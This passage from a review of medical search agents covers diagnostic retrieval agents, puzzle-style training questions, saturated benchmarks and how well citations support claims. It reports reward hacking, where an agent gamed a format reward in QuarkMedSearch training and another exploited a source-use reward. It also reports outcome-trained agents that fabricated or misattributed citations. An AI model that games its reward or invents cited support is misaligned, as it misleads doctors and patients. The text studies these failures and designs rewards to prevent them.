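The record database and most of the test cases come from the same sources. Zheng and colleagues kept 61,471 usable cases from MIMIC, a database of patients at a US hospital. They set aside 9,441 for training and testing and put the other 52,030 into the record database, which the agent searches. They divided PMC-Patients, MedDialog, RareArena and RareBench in the same way.

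No case is meant to be in both the test set and the database, but a patient can have more than one case. If someone was admitted to hospital twice, one admission might be in the test set and the other in the database, with the diagnosis attached. Splitting the cases by patient prevents this. *CDEG* (2026) split them this way in tests of another diagnostic agent that draws on earlier cases.

RareArena adds another possible overlap because its cases come from PMC-Patients, a collection of published case reports. The same report could be both a RareArena test case and a PMC-Patients record in the database, and splitting each source separately would not prevent this. The agent's score on RareArena was its lowest across the eight sets, so any such duplicates can't have revealed many answers.

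The revised paper includes a check on how much the agent depends on records very similar to the test cases. Removing roughly the 1% of records nearest to those cases lowered accuracy on RareBench by about seven points, from 71.4% to 64.3%. This is still far above the untrained model's score, so near-duplicates do not explain most of the gain. However, records from the same source can still resemble the test cases in how they describe and name diseases.

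Even the Xinhua test was not entirely new to the system. The agent had not trained on cases from the hospital, but it could retrieve other Xinhua patients' records during the test. A hospital could reasonably set up the agent the same way, with its own past patients' records, but the result is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform at a clinic without such records.

### What each part contributed

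The team first removed the rewards for intermediate steps and rewarded an agent only for its final diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points on common diseases and 22.1 on rare ones. The agent settled into a fixed routine of guessing a diagnosis, looking it up, matching similar patients and then answering.

Without the extra rewards, the agent also did not learn to write much better match queries. Zheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of the top 20 records had the correct diagnosis. This rate rose from 25.8% to 60.4% during training with all the rewards, but only slightly with the diagnosis reward alone.

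They then trained versions with fewer sources. Each row below gives the change in percentage points from the row before.

| Change | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Use long passages without shortening them | −5.2 | −5.6 |
| Remove the literature altogether | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| Also remove the disease lookup | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Also remove similar patients | −11.8 | −17.5 |

Similar-patient matching mattered most by a wide margin. Removing the literature lowered scores by only 1.4 and 2.9 points compared with the full system, and the system did better with no literature than with long, unshortened passages. The order of removal may have affected these figures, because patient records were the last source left and may have partly compensated for the others.

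This ranking may also depend on the records coming from the same sources as the test cases. *MultiDx* (2026) found a different order when it gave DeepSeek-R1 extra material for a test based on published cases. Related cases raised accuracy from 36.0% to 39.3%, whereas web search raised it to 41.6%.

Most of the medical studies above lack a comparison with a model that gets the same kind of training but no search. The last row of the ablation comes close to providing one. Subtracting all the losses from the full system's scores of 43.0% for common diseases and 49.3% for rare ones leaves about 28% and 27%, respectively. The untrained model scored no more than about 18% on any of the six familiar sets, so training without search seems to have helped a good deal. The sources then added roughly 15 points for common diseases and 22 for rare ones.

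By the same subtraction, the agent that had every source but whose training rewarded only the diagnosis scored about 26% and 27%, no better than the agent with no sources. In this study, searching helped only when training also rewarded the search.

The team also tested how the agent handled bad evidence by making every lookup, match and search return irrelevant material. Under these conditions, the share of cases with the correct disease among the agent's five diagnoses rose by nearly 10 points during training, compared with about 5 points for the agent trained on the diagnosis alone. This comes closer to testing planted false evidence than anything in the studies of prompted reflection. But it measures only the final answer, which could improve because the agent learned to reject the irrelevant material or because it learned to diagnose better from memory.

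### Three physicians and 150 cases

For the revised paper, three physicians diagnosed 150 cases. They were correct 45.6% of the time without help, 60.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch.

All three percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 450, which fits each physician having judged every case under every condition. If so, the gap between the two systems is 37 diagnoses out of 450. This is good evidence that these three physicians did better with Deep-DxSearch on these cases, but much weaker evidence about physicians in general, because each physician's 150 answers reflect one person's training, habits and willingness to accept advice. One unusually trusting or sceptical physician would make up a third of the sample. If the physicians saw the same case more than once, an earlier attempt may also have helped with a later one.

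*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a larger group of physicians. The trial randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet with RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases. The 76 who completed it diagnosed five cases each, for a total of about 380 diagnoses, fewer than the 450 per condition in the smaller study. But the gain of 21.4 percentage points with RaDaR reflects many different physicians, and random assignment allowed the trial to compare separate groups instead of comparing each physician with themselves.

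Deep-DxSearch scored low on speed, which the study measured by response time. Its average of 31.8 seconds per case is short compared with most consultations, but the score does not include the time a physician needs to read the trajectory and check its sources. The accuracy figures also do not show whether the physicians checked the advice or simply adopted it.

### How the agent failed

Zheng and colleagues also analysed 216 failures and found premature closure in 31 of the 108 rare-disease cases (29%) and 24 of the 108 common-disease cases (22%). Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence to support it or exclude the alternatives.

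These figures probably undercount premature closure, because an analysis of failures leaves out cases in which the agent stopped too early but happened to be right. The penalty for each match query might encourage early stopping, but the failure counts alone cannot establish a cause.

Some failures may occur because the case contains too little information for anyone to reach a diagnosis, rather than because of the rewards. The Xinhua cases list an average of 4.2 symptoms. In Chen and colleagues' tests at three hospitals, RaDaR's accuracy fell by 28 to 44 percentage points when it received only a list of findings instead of the full clinical record, including a drop from 66.9% to 35.1% at one hospital. Deep-DxSearch has no action for requesting more information, as a doctor would with only four symptoms.

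### An auditable trail and a tested diagnosis

A Deep-DxSearch trajectory shows which diseases the agent considered, which patients it found and what it concluded from them. In the revised paper, raters scored the individual steps highly but found only 66.7% of whole trajectories free of hallucinations (statements the model made up).

The two results are compatible because small risks add up over many steps. If each step had a 93.5% chance of being free of invention, and errors occurred independently, all six steps would be free of it about 67% of the time. The figure for the whole trajectory matters more to a doctor, since one invented finding can undermine the diagnosis even if the other five steps are sound. In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report 95.4% expert agreement with the reasoning chains of DeepRare, a related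 agent. This score measures the quality of the reasoning and doesn't establish whether the patient has the disease.

In the leukaemia case, the agent moved away from alcohol-related liver disease partly on the grounds that the man had no fluid in his abdomen and no enlarged spleen. This was a real attempt to rule out another diagnosis, and a doctor could check it. But the printed patient description mentions neither sign, so the agent may have treated unrecorded findings as absent. It then chose leukaemia largely because another patient with leukaemia had also had low platelets, high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat. Doctors confirm acute myeloid leukaemia by finding immature cells in the blood or bone marrow, but the printed trajectory doesn't mention testing either.

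The diagnosis was correct and the record of the agent's search was easy to follow, but the agent had not tested its conclusion. Everything it retrieved was about other patients or diseases in general. At most, this information could have shown the agent, or a doctor reading the record, which test to do next.

An agent needs other actions to run such a test itself. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) describes an agent that can choose from 21 physical examinations and 42 diagnostic tests and receive the results. It can also hand the case to a human instead of diagnosing. For the methotrexate patient, such an agent could order the blood count and see the result before answering.

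## Questions that memory alone cannot answer

Deep-DxSearch benefited from its sources only when training rewarded the search as well as the diagnosis. Another option is to reward only the correct answer, but use questions that an agent can't answer without finding certain facts. Rewarding the answer then also rewards finding those facts. Few questions in the usual medical tests still require a search, because the strongest models already know most of the answers.

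### MedQA has run out of room

Vals AI, a company that compares language models, last updated its *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026. OpenAI's o1 is in first place with 96.52%, and the much newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within 0.15 points of it. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated.

OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine and chatbot for doctors, has since announced a perfect score for its Darwin model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The model scored 72.8% on the harder MedXpertQA.

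A perfect score on MedQA is a little strange because a system that scores 100% must match the test's wrong answers too, unless someone corrected the test first. Ren and colleagues found many questions that refer to an image the model never receives, and earlier checks found ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

Models can also score well because they have seen the questions before. Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI models, wrote 200 new medical questions with images to extend MedXpertQA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the original questions and 64.7% on the new ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 83.5% to 62.7%. The models may have seen the original questions in training, since those are public, but the new questions may also be harder.

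### Why these questions teach an agent little

If a model correctly answers 96% of a test's questions from memory, searching can raise its score by at most four percentage points, and some of the remaining questions are faulty. The score also can't be used to distinguish an agent that searches well from one that never searches.

Questions that an agent can answer from memory are also poor for training. Suppose an agent has a 96% chance of answering each question correctly from memory and makes eight attempts at each. All eight will be correct with probability 0.96⁸, or about 72%. GRPO relies on differences in score between attempts at the same question, so the agent would learn nothing from nearly three-quarters of the questions. If each search carried a penalty, it would learn from them only to stop searching.

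A question needs a search when the answer is newer than the model's training, too obscure for the model to have learned reliably, or spread over several documents that nobody has combined. The methotrexate question probably meets none of these conditions for a leading model, since the interaction is well documented. A question about the recommendations in the 2026 bpacnz guidance would meet the first condition for a model trained before 2026.

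Models also differ in which questions they can answer from memory alone. For example, retrieval did not help GPT-5.4 on standard benchmarks, but it helped GPT-5.2 a great deal on rare cases.

### Building a question that needs a search

In 2025, Yu, Yao and colleagues introduced MedResearcher-R1, an early attempt to build such questions for medicine. They started from a knowledge graph, a network in which diseases, drugs and genes are points and the relations between them are links. They favoured points with few links, because a model is less likely to have memorised facts about them, and followed the longest paths to make questions that take several steps to answer.

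*QuarkMedSearch*, from a team at Alibaba, builds on both ideas for medical searches in Chinese. The team judged that existing medical training data called for too few searches, and it added three further stages:

1. **Start from something rare.** The program picks a poorly connected item in the team's own knowledge graph and follows links such as "complication" or "contraindication" for four to six steps. The last item becomes the answer, and a language model turns the path into a question. Several commercial models must agree on the answer.
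2. **Lengthen the chain.** The team found that leading models could still answer many of these questions from memory or with very little searching. An agent therefore searches the web for further facts and works them into the question. After each change, a strong Qwen model tries to answer without tools. If it succeeds, the agent makes the question harder. If it fails and the chain has more than ten steps, the program keeps the question.
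3. **Disguise the names.** A date becomes a period, a person becomes a job or a relationship, and a medical term becomes a description of symptoms or disease processes. "Methotrexate", for instance, might become "a drug that blocks an enzyme needed to use folate". The model revises the wording at least five times, checking each time that the question is still hard and still has one answer.
4. **Check for a single answer.** One agent attempts the question several times, and then different agents attempt it. The program keeps the question only if all of them reach the intended answer.

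This produced tens of thousands of questions. Tongyi DeepResearch, a general search agent also from Alibaba, made an average of 27.2 tool calls on a sample of questions that it could answer at least some of the time.

The check in the second stage shows only that one family of models can't answer the question from memory, and another model might be able to. The last stage throws away any question that current agents can't solve reliably, even if it's a good one.

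### One puzzle in 29 tool calls

The paper prints one of its test questions in full. It starts with light therapy for skin lymphoma, then moves to the DNA damage the light causes, an enzyme that repairs the damage, an inherited blood disorder linked to that enzyme, and a 2025 study of the disorder. The question ends by asking which honorary project a hospital affiliated with the study's corresponding author obtained in 2025.

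The trained agent named the disorder, Fanconi anaemia, before searching. It also wrongly assumed that the enzyme was FAN1, and each of its first four rounds of searching included a query with that name. It then went back to the clue about light treatment, worked forward again and identified the right enzyme, XPF. It needed about eight more rounds to find the 2025 study. The answer was the hospital's selection for a "flagship" programme combining traditional Chinese and Western medicine.

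The agent corrected a false belief using documents, which the studies of prompted reflection rarely showed. But fewer steps in the chain require searching than its length suggests. A haematologist, or a model with a good memory, can recognise Fanconi anaemia from the other clues and go straight to the study. Only the recent study, its author's hospital and the award had to be looked up, and the last two have nothing to do with treating a patient.

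### Training on the puzzles

The team started with Tongyi DeepResearch and trained it in three steps. The model was first trained to imitate short successful trajectories from several strong agents, and then longer ones of up to 128,000 tokens. For each question, the team chose the correct trajectory with the fewest actions. The last step was GRPO with eight attempts per question.

At first, the reward gave some credit for using the required format, even when the answer was wrong. The agent learned to earn that credit by always giving an answer before it ran out of space, even a wrong one. Its format score rose steadily while its accuracy fluctuated without improving. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

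The team reports that this happened even when format made up only a small part of the reward. It helps explain this result that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong, but four use the right format and earn 0.1 while the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Cutting the format reward to 0.01 would produce the same advantages.

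The team's fix was to pay for format only when the answer is correct:

- correct answer in the right format: 1
- correct answer in the wrong format: 0.8
- wrong answer: 0

In the example, all eight attempts now score 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. Accuracy rose steadily with this reward. The reward still depends only on the outcome, so the questions need answers that are hard to guess.

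Medical experts checked the 140 test questions for clarity, difficulty and a single correct answer. Some questions came from the team's own pipeline and others from existing general tests. Every model in the table could search with the same tools and prompt, and the scores are averages over three attempts.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, before medical training | 40.7 |
| After imitating short trajectories | 50.0 |
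| After imitating long trajectories as well | 52.2 |
| QuarkMedSearch, after reinforcement learning | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.1 |
| GLM-5 | 58.6 |

The trained agent performed close to the level of models many times its size. It gained 15 points, 11.5 from imitation and 3.5 from reinforcement learning, and the latter amounts to about five of the 140 questions. Reinforcement learning had the advantage in the earlier comparisons on examination questions, but long searches may require more examples to imitate.

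Some of the improvement may come from training on puzzles in the same style as the test. The team kept the main subjects of the test questions out of training, but the same pipeline generated many of the questions in both sets. But the agent also improved on BrowseComp, a general test of hard web searches that was not produced by the pipeline, from 42.7% to 47.0% in English and from 45.4% to 57.6% in Chinese.

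A much simpler change worked about as well. When the record of a search grew too long, the team deleted everything except the question and a short task description, and the agent started again. This added another 10.6 points in English and 9.6 in Chinese. The team suggests that agents often run out of space because they chose a bad plan early and kept following it.

### Finding a fact and using it

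Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEEPMED* that finding information is only part of answering a medical question, and that general search agents "find it but fail to use it". These agents look for names, dates and places, so they have the answer once they find the right page. A medical question may still require the agent to decide what a finding means for the patient and which of two conflicting sources to trust.

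The team therefore trains its own agent, DeepMed, on two types of question. DeepMed first learns to use the tools by imitating successful searches on 5,437 disguised medical puzzles. It then trains by reinforcement learning on 6,304 questions from existing medical datasets, including MedQA's training questions. The team kept only questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model usually failed, both from memory and with a simple search.

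The table compares two search agents with the models they were built from. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and CMExam uses questions from China's medical licensing examination.

| Test (% correct) | Qwen3-30B | Tongyi DeepResearch, built from it | Qwen3-14B | DeepMed, built from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, medical | 14.8 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 26.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 26.4 | 35.4 | 22.4 | 36.1 |
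| MMLU-Pro, medical | 76.9 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 79.9 |
| PubMedQA | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| MedMCQA | 73.1 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 82.6 |
| MedQA | 88.1 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 88.2 |
| CMExam | 83.8 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 91.2 |

Tongyi's gains are large on the two tests where the original model did worst, but it gained nothing on MedQA, where the original model already scored 88%. Wang and colleagues take its modest overall gains as a sign that it can't use what it finds, but the same pattern would appear if the agent used its evidence well and had little left to look up. Lee and colleagues' rare cases support the argument better, because models made mistakes even when they had the exact case report.

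Another possible reason for DeepMed's higher scores is that, like Med-RwR, it may have been able to look up the questions it was answering. During training, 13.4% of the pages it opened were on medical education sites such as AMBOSS and Medbullets, which help students prepare for the same examinations that supply many test questions.

More searching did not help DeepMed. The agent's reward for a correct answer is slightly lower if it took more rounds than the average successful attempt, though the reduction is smaller on hard questions. Without this penalty, the agent used 14.7 rounds per MedXpertQA question instead of 9.4 and scored slightly lower, 35.5% compared with 36.1%.

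### Leading models with the search turned off

The table above doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Tongyi DeepResearch and DeepMed also had extra training. A clean test would give one model the same questions with its search tool on and then off. Few such tests with a full search loop exist for the leading models of 2026, and the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 results cited earlier come from fixed retrieval.

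NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network, compares medical products with general models. Fortune (2026) reports that it tested Doximity's assistant, OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on 1,100 real cases, and that physicians made about 13,000 annotations to score potential harm. Doximity's assistant came first. These products can differ in their underlying models and instructions as well as their sources, so the ranking doesn't measure how much search contributed.

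### Hospital decisions are hard in another way

A model can also fail when it already has all the information it will be given. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from 1,000 admissions in the MIMIC hospital database, 250 from each of four periods. The model receives the patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and medicines on admission. In one task, it must identify which drugs are missing from the patient's prescriptions, and in the other, which procedures the patient had. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be correct. Some of the wrong drugs interact dangerously with the right one.

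GPT-5 had the best average, 64.1%, with 54.4% on drugs and 73.8% on procedures. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.3%. No model in this test used search.

Medical training that raised examination scores did not always help here:

| Model | MedQA before and after medical training (%) | MR-Bench before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 46.2 → 59.7 | 37.1 → 26.9 |
| m1-7B | 58.2 → 71.9 | 40.4 → 39.1 |
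| BioMed-R1-8B | 51.8 → 76.9 | 28.5 → 39.7 |

BioMed-R1 improved on both, as did every other Llama-family medical model the team tested. Those models started with much lower MR-Bench scores, so they had more room to improve. Ren and colleagues conclude that training data from examinations and synthetic cases may not reflect the complexity of hospital records.

The gap between MedQA and MR-Bench is partly due to format, since choosing a set of correct options is harder than choosing one. MR-Bench also scores answers against what the hospital did, although another drug might have been just as reasonable. Search could help a model rule out a dangerous combination, but not work out which of two suitable drugs the patient's doctors had picked.

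### Do puzzles predict success with clinicians' questions?

The puzzles differ from clinical questions in ways that make it doubtful that an agent's skill will transfer. A puzzle hides the drug's name, whereas a doctor asking about a drug will usually give it. Every clue in a puzzle is true and leads to the same answer, so an agent can confirm its answer against the clues. A patient's record, by contrast, includes irrelevant findings and lacks some relevant ones.

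MedBrowseComp, which Chen, Moreira and colleagues introduced in 2025, is between the two. It asks agents to find and combine medical facts from live websites. *QuarkMedSearch* describes it as having more than 1,000 questions curated by people, while Ren and colleagues list 605. The Alibaba team objects that such tests often confine the search to particular government websites or other fixed sources. Wang and colleagues object that MedBrowseComp doesn't test diagnosis or clinical decisions, so a high score would show that an agent can find medical facts, but not whether it can apply them.

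Some evidence suggests that practice on puzzles carries over to medical examinations. The model behind DeepMed averaged 59.7% on the seven tests, and 67.1% after it imitated searches on disguised medical puzzles. With general puzzles instead, it reached 65.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on medical content. The improvement may reflect better searching, but the model also copied the reasoning of the system that produced the examples, which could raise scores by itself.

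The most direct test comes from the Alibaba team, which also develops an agent that writes long reports answering real medical questions. The team trained one version on examples of such reports and another on a mix of such reports and puzzles. Medical experts who compared the two versions' reports preferred the version trained with puzzles in 48.9% of comparisons and the other version in 27.7%, and rated the rest as equal.

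The team calls these results preliminary, and the sample is probably small. The percentages fit 47 comparisons, with 23 wins, 13 losses and 11 ties. If that count is right, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the puzzles had made no difference.

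## Correct answers with fabricated support

Unlike the search puzzles, many examination questions let an agent earn full marks from memory. The agent can also write an explanation with citations, but a reward based only on the final answer does not take either into account.

A doctor who wants to check an answer has to rely on its citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' resistance to wrong answers fell from 92% to 34.8% when citations appeared to support those answers.

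Jiangwang Chen, Chenghao Zhang and Hengxing Cai, who developed *MedAgent-R1*, tested whether training on outcomes alone makes an agent's explanations less reliable.

### Counting unsupported claims

The agents in this study number their search results. Before giving a final answer, an agent writes a short evidence summary in which each claim should cite at least one result by number. A result entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the result is true. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that either have no citation or cite only results that don't entail them.

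Suppose an agent writes four claims about the methotrexate patient, and three follow from the passages they cite. The fourth states that blood levels of methotrexate track toxicity poorly, but the passage it cites covers only the drug interaction. The fabrication rate is 25%, because it counts every unsupported claim as fabricated, even if the claim is true, as this one is.

Chen, Zhang and Cai measured this rate on 800 questions, 200 each from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and medical MMLU, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. Three physicians listed the claims that a good evidence summary for each question should contain. A second score, evidence completeness, measures from 0 to 100 how well an agent's claims match this list.

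### One model trained three ways

All three versions of the agent use Qwen2.5-7B. They search the same clinical guidelines, drug information and PubMed abstracts, along with a database of links between medical terms.

The team first trained the model to imitate 38,000 trajectories from two larger models. They kept only trajectories that reached the correct answer and whose claims mostly followed from the retrieved text. They then used GRPO on another 12,000 questions to train two new versions from this supervised one, one with an outcome-only reward and the other with a "full" reward that also depended on its citations.

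| | Supervised | Outcome-only reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the four tests (%) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Fabrication rate (%) | 16.5 | 31.8 | 4.7 |
| Evidence completeness | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| HealthBench accuracy | 56.3 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| HealthBench safety | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. On 1,000 HealthBench consultations, it raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points but the safety score by only 0.8, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The full reward raised safety by another 13.2 points. GPT-5.5 graded these consultations with the team's own scoring guide, so the scores can't be compared with published HealthBench results.

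The same base model had a fabrication rate of 17.7% with single retrieval and no extra training, so the outcome-only agent supported its claims less well than an ordinary RAG system. Search-R1, which also learned from an outcome-only reward, had a rate of 25.2%. It had trained on general questions, so its lack of medical training may explain part of that rate. GPT-4o had a rate of 8.8% in the same search loop as the trained agents.

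An overall quality score would have hidden the loss of factual support. GPT-5.5 also graded the responses on five qualities, and the average grade rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 after outcome-only training. The grade for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but higher grades for correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the drop.

### Why the agent stops relying on its sources

Unlike a model summarising a document it was given, a search agent chooses its own sources and decides how to cite them. If it can already answer the question, it can run one search, write its claims from memory and cite whatever the search returned. A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct does not discourage this.

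Training may even encourage the habit. If retrieved passages mislead the model on familiar questions, it will succeed more often when it ignores them, and GRPO will make it ignore them more often. Support for claims fell steadily as accuracy rose during training, which is consistent with a gradual shift of this kind.

The paper illustrates the problem with the case of a 62-year-old man who has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years earlier. Both GRPO-trained agents correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin, a diabetes drug that also protects the heart. The outcome-only agent searched once and found a guideline recommending metformin plus a drug with proven heart benefits.

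It then added two claims from memory. The first, about the kidney function at which doctors can use empagliflozin, broadly matches the drug's official label. The second was that a major trial had found a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events, but the trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes. The agent with the full reward searched three times, retrieved the trial's results and reported the figure for deaths correctly.

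Neither claim from memory had a citation, so a careful doctor could have noticed the missing citations. A citation that doesn't support its claim is harder to catch, because the doctor has to open the source. The published fabrication rates count both faults together, so it is unclear how much of the 31.8% came from misleading citations.

### Replacing the evidence

To measure how much each agent's answers depended on its sources, the team replaced every search result with text retrieved for a different question. In another condition, each search returned only a message saying it had found nothing relevant. The table shows accuracy in percent.

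| Agent | Normal results | Irrelevant text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

When given irrelevant text, the full agent lost 17 points and the outcome-only agent lost 5. The outcome-only agent therefore used its sources somewhat, but it could answer most questions without them.

The exact losses are a little uncertain because the scores with normal results probably come from a larger set of questions than the other two columns. Those scores are identical to the averages on the complete tests, and no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives the supervised agent's 69.64%. The scores with irrelevant text can still be compared with each other, and the outcome-only agent's was 10.9 points higher than the full agent's.

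Keeping a high score when the search fails could also be a strength. The Deep-DxSearch team used a similar test to measure how well their agent handled bad evidence. An agent that falls back on its memory and makes this clear would be useful to a doctor, but the outcome-only agent's high fabrication rate suggests that it often didn't.

Because the full agent depends more on its sources, it would probably give more wrong answers than the outcome-only agent in a hospital with a poor search tool. Some of its errors may have been reports of insufficient evidence, as its instructions required, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish these from confident mistakes.

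### Withholding credit for unsupported answers

The full reward gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the evidence summary has adequate support:

R = g·a + 0.2v + 0.5f + 0.1c

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| a (accuracy) | 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| g (gate) | 1 if f is above zero, otherwise 0 |
| v (valid searches) | The share of searches that return text similar enough to the query |
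| f (faithfulness) | The average claim score if every claim scores above 0.7, otherwise −0.5 |
| c (conciseness) | −T/8, where T is the number of searches, with a minimum of −1 |

A trained classifier scores each claim by estimating the probability that a cited result entails it. If a claim cites several results, its score is the highest of these probabilities. A claim with no citation scores 0.

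Suppose an agent answers correctly after four valid searches, and its two claims score 0.9 and 0.8. Then f is 0.85 and c is −0.5, so

R = 1 + 0.2 + 0.425 − 0.05 = 1.575

If the second claim scores 0.4 instead, it falls below the 0.7 threshold. Now f is −0.5, the gate closes and the agent gets no credit for its correct answer:

R = 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.05 = −0.10

An outcome-only reward is 1 in both cases, so GRPO would not reinforce the supported version more than the other. The next table extends the example to wrong answers and to a reward with f but without the gate.

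| Answer and claim scores | Outcome-only | Without the gate | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 | 1.575 | 1.575 |
| Correct, 0.9 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Wrong, 0.9 and 0.4 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The gate cancels the credit for a correct answer if even one of its claims is unsupported. Such an answer then scores lower than a wrong answer with good support, whereas without the gate it would score higher. The rule is severe, but it prevents an agent from hiding an invented claim among several good ones.

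Only the best citation counts, so without the conciseness penalty an agent could game the score by running many searches and attaching a long list of results to every claim in the hope that one fits. An agent that avoids searching doesn't benefit either, since it has nothing to cite and f becomes −0.5.

The team removed parts of the reward to see what each one contributed:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) |
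|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.1 | 4.7 |
| Without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| Without the gate or the faithfulness score | 74.8 | 28.5 |
| Without the score for valid searches | 73.4 | 6.5 |
| Without the conciseness penalty | 74.9 | 5.8 |

Adding the faithfulness score reduced the rate most, from 28.5% to 12.8%, and the gate then cut the remaining rate by almost two-thirds. Accuracy hardly changed, so on these tests the agent could support its claims without answering fewer questions correctly. Doubling the weight on faithfulness to 1.0 raised evidence completeness from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.1% and the agent hedged more.

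### Similar problems in general search agents

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined Search-R1 and other agents on general questions. They used a language model to judge whether an agent's reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Search-R1 passed this check 56% of the time. A variant that was also rewarded for correct formatting passed 24% of the time, and it often went straight to its next query without discussing what it had found.

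The team didn't test the same models before reinforcement learning, so these low scores don't show that training caused the problem. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes rewards that take citations into account, to discourage shortcuts and hallucinations that happen to lead to correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 and, after the first pass through the training data, added a small reward for using search results properly. Across seven tests, the share of reasoning steps that did so rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start, the share reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%, which they attribute to the agent exploiting the reward.

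### How far to trust the medical result

Chen, Zhang and Cai repeated the main experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. Its fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with the outcome-only reward and fell to 4.3% with the full reward. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A larger model stores more knowledge, so it can answer from memory more often, but it may also be better at finding and citing sources. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

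The 4.7% rate is also partly a result of training for the test, because the full reward depends on whether cited text entails each claim, and the fabrication rate measures nearly the same thing on questions from the same families of tests. The team used a different model for the final judgments, so the agent could not simply have learned the quirks of the training classifier. However, the results don't establish that the agent would do as well on the messier questions that doctors ask. This concern applies less to the rise in fabrication under outcome-only training, which didn't reward citations.

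A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar rates of 17.2%, 32.5% and 5.2% for the three versions. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. They were more willing to accept claims that required one step of medical inference from the source, so GPT-5.5 may have been slightly too strict. The training classifier made more mistakes, missing about one in six unsupported claims in a test on 200 examples.

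Even a perfect entailment check could not show whether the evidence led to the answer. An agent could choose an answer from memory, search for text that agrees with it and then write claims that all pass the check. The team acknowledges this limit, although the full agent performed much worse with irrelevant text, which suggests that its sources affected many of its answers. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) addresses the problem more directly, on general questions, by rewarding steps that depend on the retrieved evidence. The method measures this dependence by scoring steps with the evidence hidden.

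The check also covers only the claims in the evidence summary, not the diagnosis, and the reward compares the final answer only with the reference answer. An agent that cited good sources on the methotrexate interaction and then diagnosed marrow suppression without a blood count would still earn credit for accuracy if its diagnosis matched the reference. An agent also loses no reward for leaving out a passage that contradicts its answer. The gate therefore makes an explanation easier to check but does not provide closed-loop verification.

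### Citation support in other medical systems

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well sources supported seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

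Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, asked four models to answer 500 biomedical questions using three or five retrieved abstracts. According to an entailment classifier, only 27% to 41% of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Giving the models the correct documents improved their answers but barely improved their citations, so better retrieval alone would not fix the unsupported citations.

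The strongest evidence from human judges comes from *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues. In this contest, experts judged 17 systems that answered 30 health questions from the public and cited PubMed abstracts. The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 23% to 92%, with an average of 63%. One system gave acceptable answers to 29 of the 30 questions, but only 29% of its citations supported their sentences. That system used an ordinary Llama model with retrieval, so correct answers with poor support can also occur without reinforcement learning on search.

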